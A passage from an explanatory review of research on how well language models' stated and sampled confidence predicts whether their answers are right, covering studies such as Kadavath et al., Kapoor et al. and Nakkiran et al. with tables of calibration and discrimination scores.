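Stated confidence can still be useful when it clusters at a few values. GPT-5.2 had an AUROC of 0.88 and an ECE of 0.08, even though three values covered 85% of its answers. Two values are enough for good discrimination if a model gives one mostly to right answers and the other mostly to wrong ones, so rounding alone can't explain the near-chance results in Xiong et al. All six newer models had an AUROC of at least 0.74, which suggests progress since 2023, although the two studies used mostly different questions.

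Dai and Wang then varied the scale. When the lowest permitted value was 60 instead of 0, the models' answers still bunched near the top. The models also still gave round numbers disproportionately often on irregular scales, such as 0 to 73. These results suggest that the models partly choose familiar numbers instead of locating their confidence within the range. This matters because a number's meaning depends on the scale. On a scale from 60 to 100, 90 is only three-quarters of the way up.

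The models' habit of favouring certain numbers is consistent with imitation, but post-training could also teach a model to favour "95". The test included no base models, so it doesn't show where the habit came from.

A confidence scale from 0 to 20 worked better than the usual 0 to 100. The comparison used metacognitive efficiency, a ratio that measures how much of the information available from the task itself is reflected in a model's confidence, with 1 meaning all of it. The shorter scale raised the ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2, from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick, and from 0.71 to 0.79 for an older 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and gave the weakest separation of right from wrong answers in every model.

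These gains are modest, and part of them may come from how Dai and Wang measured them. They classified answers as high or low confidence using cutoffs at 90% and 95% of the scale. On the 0-to-5 scale, both cutoffs separate only a 5 from everything else, so some of the difference between scales could depend on where the permitted numbers fall relative to the cutoffs. Changing the scale is still easy to try, since it only requires rewording the prompt.

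### Better signals inside the model

A model may have better information than its stated number reflects. The gap is clearest in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 4 billion parameters. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis, then tested the model on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. It was right 57% of the time but stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers. The AUROC for its stated confidence was 0.554, where 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

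Other signals from the same model did much better. The spread of its probabilities over the first token of the answer had an AUROC of 0.701. Cacioli also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. Their AUROC ranged from 0.619 to 0.837, depending on the layer and token position.

The probes learned from answers already marked right or wrong, so they might pick up signs that a question is hard which the model never uses when it states a confidence. The first-token signal required no such training, which makes it more direct evidence that the stated number left out useful information.

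Cacioli tried to train the model to state this information. For each of 2,000 other questions, Cacioli based the training target on how many of ten sampled answers were right. The registered plan kept only questions for which the most common answer was correct. This removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, and AUROC fell to 0.509. Accuracy fell to 49.6%.

In a further experiment outside the registered plan, Cacioli restored the missing questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. The trained model nearly always gave a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Of the answers it marked 5%, 22% were right, compared with 77% of those it marked 95%. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than before, but the probabilities were still too extreme. Accuracy was again about 50%, so the training had also damaged its answers. The positive result needs replication.

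The gap was much smaller in a larger Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) also used TriviaQA and reported an AUROC of 0.71 for stated confidence and 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The prompts differed from Cacioli's, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

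Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a model works out its stated confidence only when the prompt asks for it, or has already evaluated the answer by then. Their tests focused on the line break right after the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at that point can't depend on a later request for confidence.

In one experiment, the team took the activations at this line break from a low-confidence answer and inserted them while the model was rating a high-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swaps between two high-confidence answers had no comparable effect.

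They then blocked parts of the model's attention, the mechanism that lets it use information from earlier tokens. When the final position had no direct access to the question and answer, about 10% of the stated confidences changed, no more than in a control test. Blocking its access to the line break changed about 21%. This suggests that the model gathers information about its answer at the line break and retrieves it when asked for a rating. This is probably not the only mechanism, since the disruption was only partial and the information seemed to travel by other routes when the prompt was longer.

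The stored information was also more than a copy of the token probabilities. Several measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues see this as evidence of a "richer evaluation" of the answer. But token probability was still slightly better at predicting whether the answer was right.

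Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that push stated confidence too high. They studied two chat models with about 3 billion parameters, one from Qwen2.5 and one from Llama 3.2. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly but confidently, replaced its answer with the right one, and selected cases in which its confidence then fell sharply. By tracing what changed inside the model, they found a small group of components that raised the stated number. Many of these components were the same across all three question sets, and they responded to the chosen answer largely regardless of whether it was right.

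This is compatible with what Kumaran and colleagues found. A model could evaluate its answer and still have a separate tendency to overstate its confidence. The stated confidence would then be too high but still somewhat informative, as in many of the results above.

Reducing the influence of ten of these components greatly improved calibration. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the best settings cut the ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to about 0.02 for Llama. The improvements on MMLU were smaller, about 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama.

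Zhao and colleagues evaluated these changes with ECE, Brier scores and calibration curves, so they didn't directly measure discrimination. The Llama results suggest a trade-off between calibration and discrimination. Strengthening the intervention from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Since the intervention changed only the confidence and not the answers, a worse Brier score despite better calibration means the confidence must have become less informative about which answers were right.

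The researchers propose looking for the same components before and after post-training. This would also help test the imitation explanation, because a habit copied from human text should already appear in the base model.

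## Training a model to predict whether it is right: P(IK) and Kapoor et al. (2024)

If a model has better information about its answers than its stated confidence reflects, training might bring that information out. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before proposing any answer to a question, the probability that they would get it right. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". Predicting it is harder than judging a finished answer.

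P(True) is about whether a proposed answer, such as "James Monroe", is correct, which doesn't depend on who gives it. One model may know who the third president was and another may not, so P(IK) depends on the model. This makes it a more direct test of whether a model knows what it knows. But P(IK) requires training, so it can't support the claim that prompting alone is enough to get calibrated uncertainty from a model.

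### How P(IK) works

The team sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and graded them. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". Training minimised the cross-entropy, which for this question and a predicted probability p is

L(p) = −(20/30) · log p − (10/30) · log(1 − p)

This loss is smallest at p = 20/30, so the 30 labels together teach the model to predict 67%.

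The prediction comes from a "value head", an extra output that converts the model's activations at the last token of the question into a probability. The team trained the whole model along with this head. The head's output is useless before training, so this version of P(IK) can't be zero-shot.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained the model to state its confidence as text. The prompt asked "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and the model learned to reply with a percentage in steps of ten. They hoped worked examples in the prompt would then help greatly on unfamiliar kinds of question. Early trials brought no major gains, so they used the value head instead, though they thought the text version deserved another try.

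Each TriviaQA question still came after ten other trivia questions with their answers, which showed the model what form an answer should take. P(IK) is therefore the chance of answering correctly with that prompt.

A model can also be likely to answer correctly without having the relevant knowledge. Owain Evans, who co-authored the GPT-3 study by Lin et al., suggested the example of asking a model to name a composite number from 1 to 100. Since 74 of the numbers in that range are composite, a model that picked any number from it at random would be right about three times in four. A P(IK) of 0.75 would then be well calibrated, even if the model had not learned what "composite" means.

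### From trivia to other tasks

After training on TriviaQA, the larger models' P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions, while the smallest models had higher errors. Predicting correctness on other kinds of tasks was a harder test. The table compares two versions of the 52-billion-parameter model, one trained on TriviaQA alone and the other on the tasks in the first four rows.

| Test questions | AUROC, TriviaQA only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, TriviaQA only | Brier score, four tasks |
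|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia, the model separated easy arithmetic from hard arithmetic very well, with an AUROC of 0.928. Its Brier score of 0.194 was poor by comparison because its probabilities were miscalibrated. Outside TriviaQA, the model was mostly underconfident.

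On Lambada, where the model fills in a missing word, both measures were bad. P(IK) was low for nearly every question, and the Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would get. Training on all four tasks, including Lambada, fixed this, so the model could learn to predict its success there, but the result doesn't show that it could do so from other tasks alone.

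GSM8k is the only dataset in the table that was new to both versions. Broader training raised the AUROC on GSM8k from 0.624 to 0.752, which is real generalisation, but it also made the mostly underconfident model overconfident. As Kadavath and colleagues point out, the fall in the Brier score is less meaningful because the model failed most of these problems.

Some of the error in the table's Brier scores may come from the scoring method. The team counted a question as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, a P(IK) of 0.6 is exactly correct but still gets an error of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

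When models were trained only on TriviaQA, AUROC on arithmetic, Lambada and Python generally rose with model size. The models differ only in size, so this is good evidence that larger models, once trained to predict whether they are right, generalise better to other tasks.

### Source articles and hints

P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised P(IK) to 78%, although the model had never trained on questions with articles attached. Relevant articles raised P(IK) across TriviaQA, and short ones raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

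An experiment with GSM8k suggests that not just any extra text would have had this effect. The team added part or all of a worked solution to each problem as a hint, and P(IK) generally rose as the hint got longer. Hints taken from a different problem lowered it. Misleading hints, made from the model's own failed attempts, produced a lower P(IK) than correct ones but still partly fooled the model.

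These results suggest that the model has learned to estimate whether it can produce the answer from everything available to it, including the prompt. They rule out the idea that P(IK) only reflects which topics the model tends to get right, since the rodeo question has the same topic with or without the article.

### Zero-shot confidence without answer options

Kapoor and colleagues claim that prompting alone is not enough to produce calibrated uncertainty. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on MMLU with the answer options removed, so the models had to write their own answers. They included worked examples in the prompts for answers but not in the prompts for confidence.

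Kapoor et al. (2024) measured zero-shot confidence mainly with a form of P(True) and with a stated probability. With both methods, ECE did not improve as models became more accurate, and AUROC rose only slightly. Even the best model's zero-shot confidence was far worse than that of a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, the weakest of the fine-tuned models.

They also compared token probabilities with and without listed answer options. When the models chose a letter, the probability of that letter separated right answers from wrong ones better in the more capable models. When they wrote an answer, the average probability of its tokens generally did not predict whether the answer was right, and did not become a better predictor in the more capable models. The subject matter was the same, so this is strong evidence that the listed options account for much of the good results seen in multiple-choice tests.

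GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the written answers. On five subjects that the researchers also graded by hand, its estimate of a model's accuracy was off by 8.7 percentage points on average. GPT-4's estimate was off by 4.5 points, but the researchers chose GPT-3.5 Turbo because it was cheaper and faster. Errors of this size could distort ECE noticeably, though they would affect the fine-tuned models too.

### Fine-tuning on graded answers

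The proposed remedy is to train a model on many of its own answers, each marked right or wrong, to predict whether an answer is right. Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned six models on about 20,000 questions from 16 existing datasets: Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, Mistral with 7 billion, and a chat version of each. The model makes this prediction after it answers, not before as with P(IK), so it can check what it has written.

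They compared three designs:

- A probe leaves the model unchanged and trains a small network to read the activations in its last layer.
- LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds small trainable matrices to the model, so that the activations can change too.
- LoRA with a prompt also asks in words whether the answer is correct, and reads the confidence from the model's choice between two labels, much as P(True) does.

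The probe alone beat the zero-shot methods on multiple-choice questions, but the third design was clearly better on written answers. This suggests that a small network can't extract all the useful information from the unmodified activations.

This kind of training can also disturb the model's original predictions, so Kapoor et al. added a penalty for moving too far from them. The penalty greatly improved the fine-tuned models' calibration, reducing average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%, but barely improved discrimination, with AUROC rising from 0.702 to 0.716.

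About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the zero-shot and sampling methods, and they were almost as useful as the full set of 20,000. More data kept helping, but the gains shrank after about 5,000 examples.

On MMLU, fine-tuning improved both ECE and AUROC, with or without answer options. The paper shows those results as charts. It gives numbers before and after fine-tuning for a harder test, 62 easy programming problems from LeetCode. The training data contained no programming.

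| Model | Problems solved | ECE, zero-shot | ECE, fine-tuned | AUROC, zero-shot | AUROC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 of 62 | 41.0% | 46.4% | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 of 62 | 70.2% | 21.4% | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 of 62 | 52.7% | 56.1% | 0.47 | 0.70 |

AUROC rose by about 0.2 in every model, but ECE improved in only one and got slightly worse in the others. The Llama figures are weak evidence because they depend on only two right answers. Still, the pattern matches the P(IK) results on arithmetic. In both studies, confidence estimates trained on one kind of question were much better at ranking a model's chances on another kind than at giving accurate probabilities. Anyone who uses a trained confidence estimate on new tasks should expect to recalibrate it.

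Transfer was easier when only the form of the question changed. Models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions usually beat the zero-shot baseline on written answers, and transfer from written answers to multiple-choice questions worked even better. The fine-tuned models also gave lower confidence on questions with no known answer.

Kapoor and colleagues then tested whether people use better confidence estimates. In their study, 181 participants answered MMLU questions with help from Mistral 7B Instruct and saw a confidence score beside each of its answers. Participants followed the model more often when an informative score was high, but largely ignored randomly generated scores. The weakest participants benefited most, while the effect on average accuracy was smaller. Confidence scores could matter more in ordinary use, because participants learned after each question whether they had been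 right, and people using a chat assistant usually don't.

### Does this refute Kadavath et al.?

Kadavath et al. (2022) and Kapoor et al. (2024) agree where they tested the same thing. Both found that more capable models assign better-calibrated probabilities to listed answer options, and that models are poorly calibrated when they judge their own answers without examples from the task. Both also found that training on graded answers helps.

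Kapoor et al. did not test the condition that gave Kadavath et al. their good P(True) results, a prompt with 20 graded answers from the same task. Prompting this way and training both require graded answers, so the practical choice is between putting 20 in the prompt and training on 1,000. Neither paper compares the two on the same models. Kapoor et al. do refute a stronger view that readers sometimes take from the earlier paper, that a capable model will reliably judge its own written answers if simply asked.

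The two papers differ on the trend with scale. In Kadavath et al., AUROC rose with size when models judged their own answers, and calibration also improved with size on most tasks when the prompt included six fixed examples. Kapoor et al. found a slight rise in AUROC and no improvement in ECE. Kadavath et al. tested a single family of base models over a 65-fold range of sizes. Kapoor et al. covered a narrower range, mixed three families, and included chat versions, which would make a real trend harder to see. The trend may also depend on the examples, which Kapoor et al. left out.

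It is also hard to prove that prompting fails in general, because another prompt might work. Kapoor and colleagues found that none of the prompting strategies from Tian et al. was consistently better than the others. But the newest models they tested date from 2024, and the stated confidence of some later models separates right answers from wrong ones considerably better.

### Expected success on a question

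P(IK) has had a revival under another name. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, argue that most calibration research uses the wrong target when the aim is to predict whether a model can handle a question. A model that samples its answers may be right on one try and wrong on the next. They therefore compare confidence with the expected accuracy on a question x:

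μ(x) = the probability that a sampled answer to x is right

Yang, Wu and colleagues call agreement with μ "capability calibration". They estimate μ from 100 samples per question, whereas Kadavath et al. estimated the same target from 30. For a question that a model gets right half the time, the larger sample reduces the typical error in the estimate from 9 percentage points to 5.

The two targets give different Brier scores for the same confidence. If s is the confidence in a question and y is 1 or 0 for one sampled answer, then on average

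(s − y)² = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The last term is the randomness of the answers, which no prediction made beforehand can remove. On a question with μ = 0.5, a confidence of 50% perfectly forecasts the model's chance of success, but it still has an error of 0.25 when scored against single answers.

With a good estimate of μ, a system could decide how many attempts to make at each question before the model writes anything. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ, so a model with a 30% chance per attempt has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in four. On a set of mathematics problems, Yang, Wu and colleagues used a trained probe to predict whether Qwen3 8B would succeed at least once in 64 attempts. The mean squared error was 0.013. Predicting from whether one sampled answer was actually correct gave an error of 0.154, because one success or failure is weak evidence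 about 64 attempts.

They also tested zero-shot versions of P(IK), which Kadavath et al. couldn't do with an untrained value head. In one prompt, they asked the model for the probability that it would answer the question correctly. In another, they asked whether it could answer the question and took the probability of "Yes". They call the second method P(True), although the model sees no proposed answer. The table gives Brier scores against μ. Random guessing would score between about 0.26 and 0.31.

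| Model | Method | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Stated probability | 0.272 | 0.274 | 0.063 | 0.156 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Probability of "Yes" | 0.170 | 0.042 | 0.139 | 0.245 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Trained probe | 0.110 | 0.013 | 0.037 | 0.100 |
| Qwen3 8B | Stated probability | 0.246 | 0.467 | 0.098 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3 8B | Probability of "Yes" | 0.325 | 0.601 | 0.112 | 0.155 |
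| Qwen3 8B | Trained probe | 0.116 | 0.031 | 0.047 | 0.099 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Stated probability | 0.120 | 0.189 | 0.019 | 0.080 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probability of "Yes" | 0.244 | 0.600 | 0.022 | 0.122 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Trained probe | 0.103 | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.088 |

Asking the model for the probability that it was right worked well for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, except on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. On MATH and MMLU, its stated probability was about as good as the probe. For Qwen3 8B, asking was worse than random guessing on SimpleQA, which means it gave high probabilities to many questions it couldn't answer. The zero-shot result depends heavily on the model, but the comparison doesn't show whether size is the reason, because the three models come from different developers.

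Much of the zero-shot error was miscalibration that labelled data could correct. The team fitted a curve that maps each stated confidence to the success rate observed at that level, without reversing the order of any two confidences. On SimpleQA, this cut the error for Qwen3's stated probability from 0.467 to 0.027, slightly below the probe's. This is weak evidence of judgment, because a model that fails nearly every question can get a small error by giving low confidence to every answer. On TriviaQA, the same correction left an error of 0.166, compared with 0.116 for the probe, so the probe evidently used information that the stated probability lacked.

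### Training with rewards

Fine-tuning a model to predict whether it can answer a question can change its ability to answer. Kadavath et al. didn't report whether their models answered worse after P(IK) training. Kapoor and colleagues avoided the problem by using one set of weights to answer and another to judge. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, wanted one model to do both.

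Their models had to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. Without training, the two Qwen3 models tested on programming chose to solve almost every problem. To create training labels, the team had each model attempt every problem five times. A mathematics problem was labelled "solve" if the model got it right at least once. Science questions required at least three correct attempts, since they came with answer options that made guessing easier.

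One group of models was trained directly on the labels. Another was trained by reinforcement learning: each model wrote a short rationale and a decision, and received a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't. The table shows the results in mathematics for the Qwen3 family. The score is macro F1, which measures accuracy separately for the "solve" and "pass on" decisions and averages the two. A model that always makes the same choice can't score above 0.5. The last two columns compare each model's problem-solving before and after training.

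| Model | Untrained | Trained on labels | Trained with rewards | Ability kept, labels | Ability kept, rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 10.5% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 13.3% | 100.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 89.2% | 101.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 84.3% | 100.9% |

Training on bare labels nearly destroyed the mathematical ability of the two smaller models. Training with rewards left that ability intact and led to better decisions at every model size. Gentler forms of label training, such as LoRA, did much less damage but still led to worse decisions than training with rewards.

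Neither the untrained nor the reward-trained scores improved with model size. This is one of the few comparisons within a single model family, and it goes against the idea that larger models are better at predicting their own failures. The result isn't decisive, though, because macro F1 depends on how often a model fails. A larger model fails less often, so each wrong decision to pass a problem on counts for more, and the model can score lower even if it predicts its failures equally well.

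The learned decisions carried over fairly well to other subjects and problem sets. After training on mathematics or science, Qwen3 1.7B improved from 0.36 to as much as 0.64 on 722 programming problems, and Qwen3 4B improved from 0.41 to as much as 0.63. On an unfamiliar set of mathematics problems, Qwen3 4B chose to solve 90.7% of the easiest problems and 5.8% of the hardest.

These rewards teach a decision, not a calibrated confidence. If q is the chance that the correct label is "solve", choosing to solve earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average. That is positive whenever q is above one half, so the best choice is the same at 51% as at 99%. To teach graded confidence, the reward has to depend on the number itself. One option is to have the model state a probability p and give it a reward of −(p − y)², the negative of the squared error in the Brier score, where y is 1 for success and 0 for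 failure. If the true chance of success is q, the average reward is

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²

which is highest at p = q. Under such a reward, a model does best by stating its actual chance of success, and exaggeration costs it on average. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues cite work by Damani and colleagues (2026) that uses reinforcement learning to train calibrated confidence, but note that it doesn't extensively check which individual problems a model can still solve afterwards.

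### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A model can predict its own success better than chance without any special knowledge of itself, because some questions are hard for every model and it can recognise them. A predictor can also learn a model's weaknesses, such as chemistry, from its record of right and wrong answers, but an outsider could learn them from the same record. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a model has privileged knowledge of itself only if it predicts its own behaviour better than another model does from the same outside information.

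Studies that apply this kind of test to models' behaviour disagree. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' answers about themselves matched their own behaviour (0.27) hardly better than they matched other models' behaviour (0.25). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own choices helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from other families of models did, even when those models were stronger. Neither result is about whether a model knows its answer is right.

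Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. They trained each model to predict whether it would answer TriviaQA questions correctly, then looked at the questions that only one model got right.

| | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) of model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
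| Average P(IK) of model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model's average P(IK) was about six points higher on the questions that only it could answer than on those that only the other could answer. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, it would have been higher on the same set of questions for both models. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model, but not much, since both models averaged below 50% even on questions they got right.

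This doesn't yet show privileged knowledge, because each model had trained on its own record. In a second experiment, the team trained both models on both records. On A's record, both models reached an AUROC of 0.863. On B's record, B reached 0.872 and A reached 0.846, but B may simply have been the better learner. Averaging the two differences to allow for that leaves an advantage of about 0.013 for predicting oneself, small enough that it could be noise.

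Kapoor and colleagues found that models had no advantage in judging their own answers. After training, Mistral 7B judged Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 7B did. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) similarly reports that two larger models, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, learned to judge each other's MMLU answers about as well as their own.

In these experiments, however, the judge saw the answer. Whether a finished answer is right depends on facts about the world, so a judge that knows the subject better should do better regardless of who wrote the answer. The results count against the idea that a model needs special knowledge of itself to judge its own answers. They are much weaker evidence about P(IK), which requires the judge to predict what a particular model will do.

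Question difficulty explains a good part of the judges' performance, and checking the answer adds to it. Kapoor and colleagues repeated their training with each answer replaced by a wrong one, but kept the original correct-or-incorrect labels. The judge could then learn only which questions the model tended to get wrong. It did surprisingly well, about as well as a probe, but clearly worse than a judge trained on the real answers.

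The best recent evidence about predictions made before answering comes from Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues. They estimated how often each Qwen3 model solved each of the 722 programming problems, and used the success rate of OLMoE, an unrelated open model, to measure each problem's general difficulty. After they controlled for OLMoE's success rate, the correlation between a model's decisions and its own success was between 0.22 and 0.32. When they instead controlled for the model's own success rate, the correlation between its decisions and OLMoE's success was at most 0.09. The models had trained only on mathematics or science, so they couldn't have learned their record in programming.

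OLMoE is only a rough measure of difficulty, though. If all Qwen models can easily solve certain problems that OLMoE can't, a model could do well on this test by predicting which problems Qwen models in general can solve. The researchers partly addressed this by swapping decisions between Qwen3 models of different sizes. Decisions trained for the 8-billion-parameter model were much too optimistic for the 1.7-billion-parameter one, while the smaller model's own decisions matched its overall success rate almost exactly. This comparison tests whether a model attempts the right number of problems, but not whether it chooses the right ones. A stricter test would compare models of equal ability, as Kadavath et al. did with their two 12-billion-parameter models.

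## What pretraining gives and later training changes: Nakkiran et al. (2025)

Models needed training on graded answers to predict, before answering, whether they would be right. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple argue that ordinary pretraining already gives base models one reliable kind of confidence without graded answers. This confidence is the share of a model's sampled answers that agree in meaning, so researchers don't have to ask the model how sure it is.

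Suppose someone samples 50 answers to "What is the capital of France?" at temperature 1 and has a second model group them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 70%. In symbols, let p(z) be the probability that the model writes the string z, and B(z) the meaning of that string. The probability of a meaning k is

π(k) = Σ p(z), summed over every z with B(z) = k

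and the confidence is the largest π(k). If the model is semantically calibrated, its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where 70% of its samples agree.

It isn't obvious why pretraining would produce this, since the model learns to predict tokens and nothing in the training marks "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer.

### How training on tokens could calibrate meanings

Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where 70% of its samples agree. A simple correction would then reduce its training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. On each of these questions, scale down every string with the most common meaning until together they hold 60%, and scale up all the other strings to hold 40%. When the common answer is right, the loss rises by log(0.7/0.6), or 0.154. When it is wrong, the loss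 falls by log(0.4/0.3), or 0.288. The average change is

0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023

Every string in a group changes by the same factor, so the wording of the answers drops out of the sum. A loss defined on tokens can therefore favour calibration at the level of meaning.

Nakkiran and colleagues propose that pretraining makes such easy improvements, so errors of this kind should mostly disappear. Some steps of their argument are better supported than others.

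They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this type would lower its loss. A version of the theorem also covers models that are nearly calibrated.

The claim that pretraining finds the easy corrections is an assumption. The nearest proof, by Błasiok and colleagues (2024), is weaker. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then minimising the loss over slightly larger networks yields a network that those corrections cannot improve. Real training may not reach that minimum.

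The argument also has to define when a correction is easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so making "Paris" answers less likely means adjusting token probabilities from the first token, before any answer exists. The adjustment at each token depends on how likely the text is to end up meaning Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model with access to those likelihoods needs only a small extra circuit to compute the corrected token probabilities. This shows that the model could represent the correction, but it is still a conjecture that training would learn it.

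The theory therefore applies only when the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing. It doesn't have to identify the right answer. On an obscure trivia question, a model can meet this condition by predicting that its guesses will scatter over a dozen names. It will usually fail to meet it on a long mathematical problem, because it can't predict its final answer before doing the working. The theory thus predicts calibration for base models that answer directly, but not for chain-of-thought answers or for models trained on rewards.

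It also covers only questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't expect calibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite misconceptions that many writers share.

The theory offers a reason why image classifiers behaved so differently in Guo and colleagues' experiments, where larger networks were more overconfident. Language model developers watch the loss on unseen text and stop training before it rises. Classifier developers often keep training while the loss on new images gets worse, because they care about accuracy.

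### The experiments

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. (They cite Gemma, Google's open model family, so "Gemini" is probably a slip.) They took up to 10,000 questions each from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, GSM8k and OpenMathInstruct-2, which is mainly competition-level mathematics. They prompted the models to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics, a chain of thought, then drew 50 samples per question and measured a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE).

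Every prompt contained five worked examples, so these are not zero-shot results, but the examples were only questions with answers in the desired style. In Kadavath et al. (2022), the 20 examples that made P(True) work also marked each answer as right or wrong, which showed the model roughly how often its answers were right. The five-example prompts contained no such information, so the calibration must have come from pretraining.

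Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, and it made little difference which of the two they used. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated in every answer style, usually because they were overconfident.

Chain of thought harmed calibration in mathematics even for base models, which became underconfident. The measure defines confidence as the share of samples that give the most common answer. If 55% of the samples reach the right number and the rest are spread over many wrong ones, the most common answer is right, but its confidence is only 55%. When this happens on nearly every question, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is far below it. Post-trained models that reasoned in writing were underconfident on GSM8k and overconfident on the harder problems.

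The team also tested the theory's condition directly by training a small LoRA adapter on each of five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model. Each adapter had to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of final answers the model would produce when sampled. Models whose adapters did this well were better calibrated. The experiment covered only 15 combinations of size and answer style, and five of them used chain of thought, so much of the correlation could come from differences between styles. Still, the adapters' performance predicts calibration without using any correct answers, and a rival explanation would have to do the same.

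A semantically calibrated model can't necessarily report its confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues measure confidence by sampling many answers and grouping them by meaning, and they don't study the confidence a model states. Their results make it more plausible that a base model contains the information P(True) is meant to measure, since the model must in some sense anticipate its own answers, but they don't show that a zero-shot question can elicit it.

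### No improvement with size

Developers rarely publish how they trained their models, so Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale. Among base models that answered directly, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated.

This differs from the multiple-choice results of Kadavath et al., where larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases. Both findings can be true because Nakkiran et al. measure confidence by how often sampled answers agree, while Kadavath et al. use the probability the model gives to each option's letter. The theory in Nakkiran et al. has no term for model size, and a small model whose samples rarely agree is still calibrated if it is right equally rarely. A lettered question also requires the model to connect each option with its letter, which small models may do less reliably.

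Even when calibration error stays constant, larger models' Brier scores can improve, so their confidence can still be more informative about their answers. This seems to happen in the multiple-choice tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, which used lettered MMLU questions without worked examples. The tests compared two model sizes in each of three families, before and after post-training.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | Brier score, base | Brier score, post-trained |
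|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.171 | 0.201 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.123 | 0.143 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.171 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.114 | 0.143 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.197 | 0.416 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.142 | 0.245 |

The larger base model had a slightly lower calibration error in two families and a higher one in Gemma, but its Brier score was clearly better in all three. These scores count all four options, exactly one of which is right, so the share of right answers is 25% for every model. The better Brier scores therefore mean that the larger models' probabilities carried more information about which option was right. Two sizes per family give only weak evidence about scale, but few other zero-shot comparisons of base models exist.

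### What post-training does to the same models

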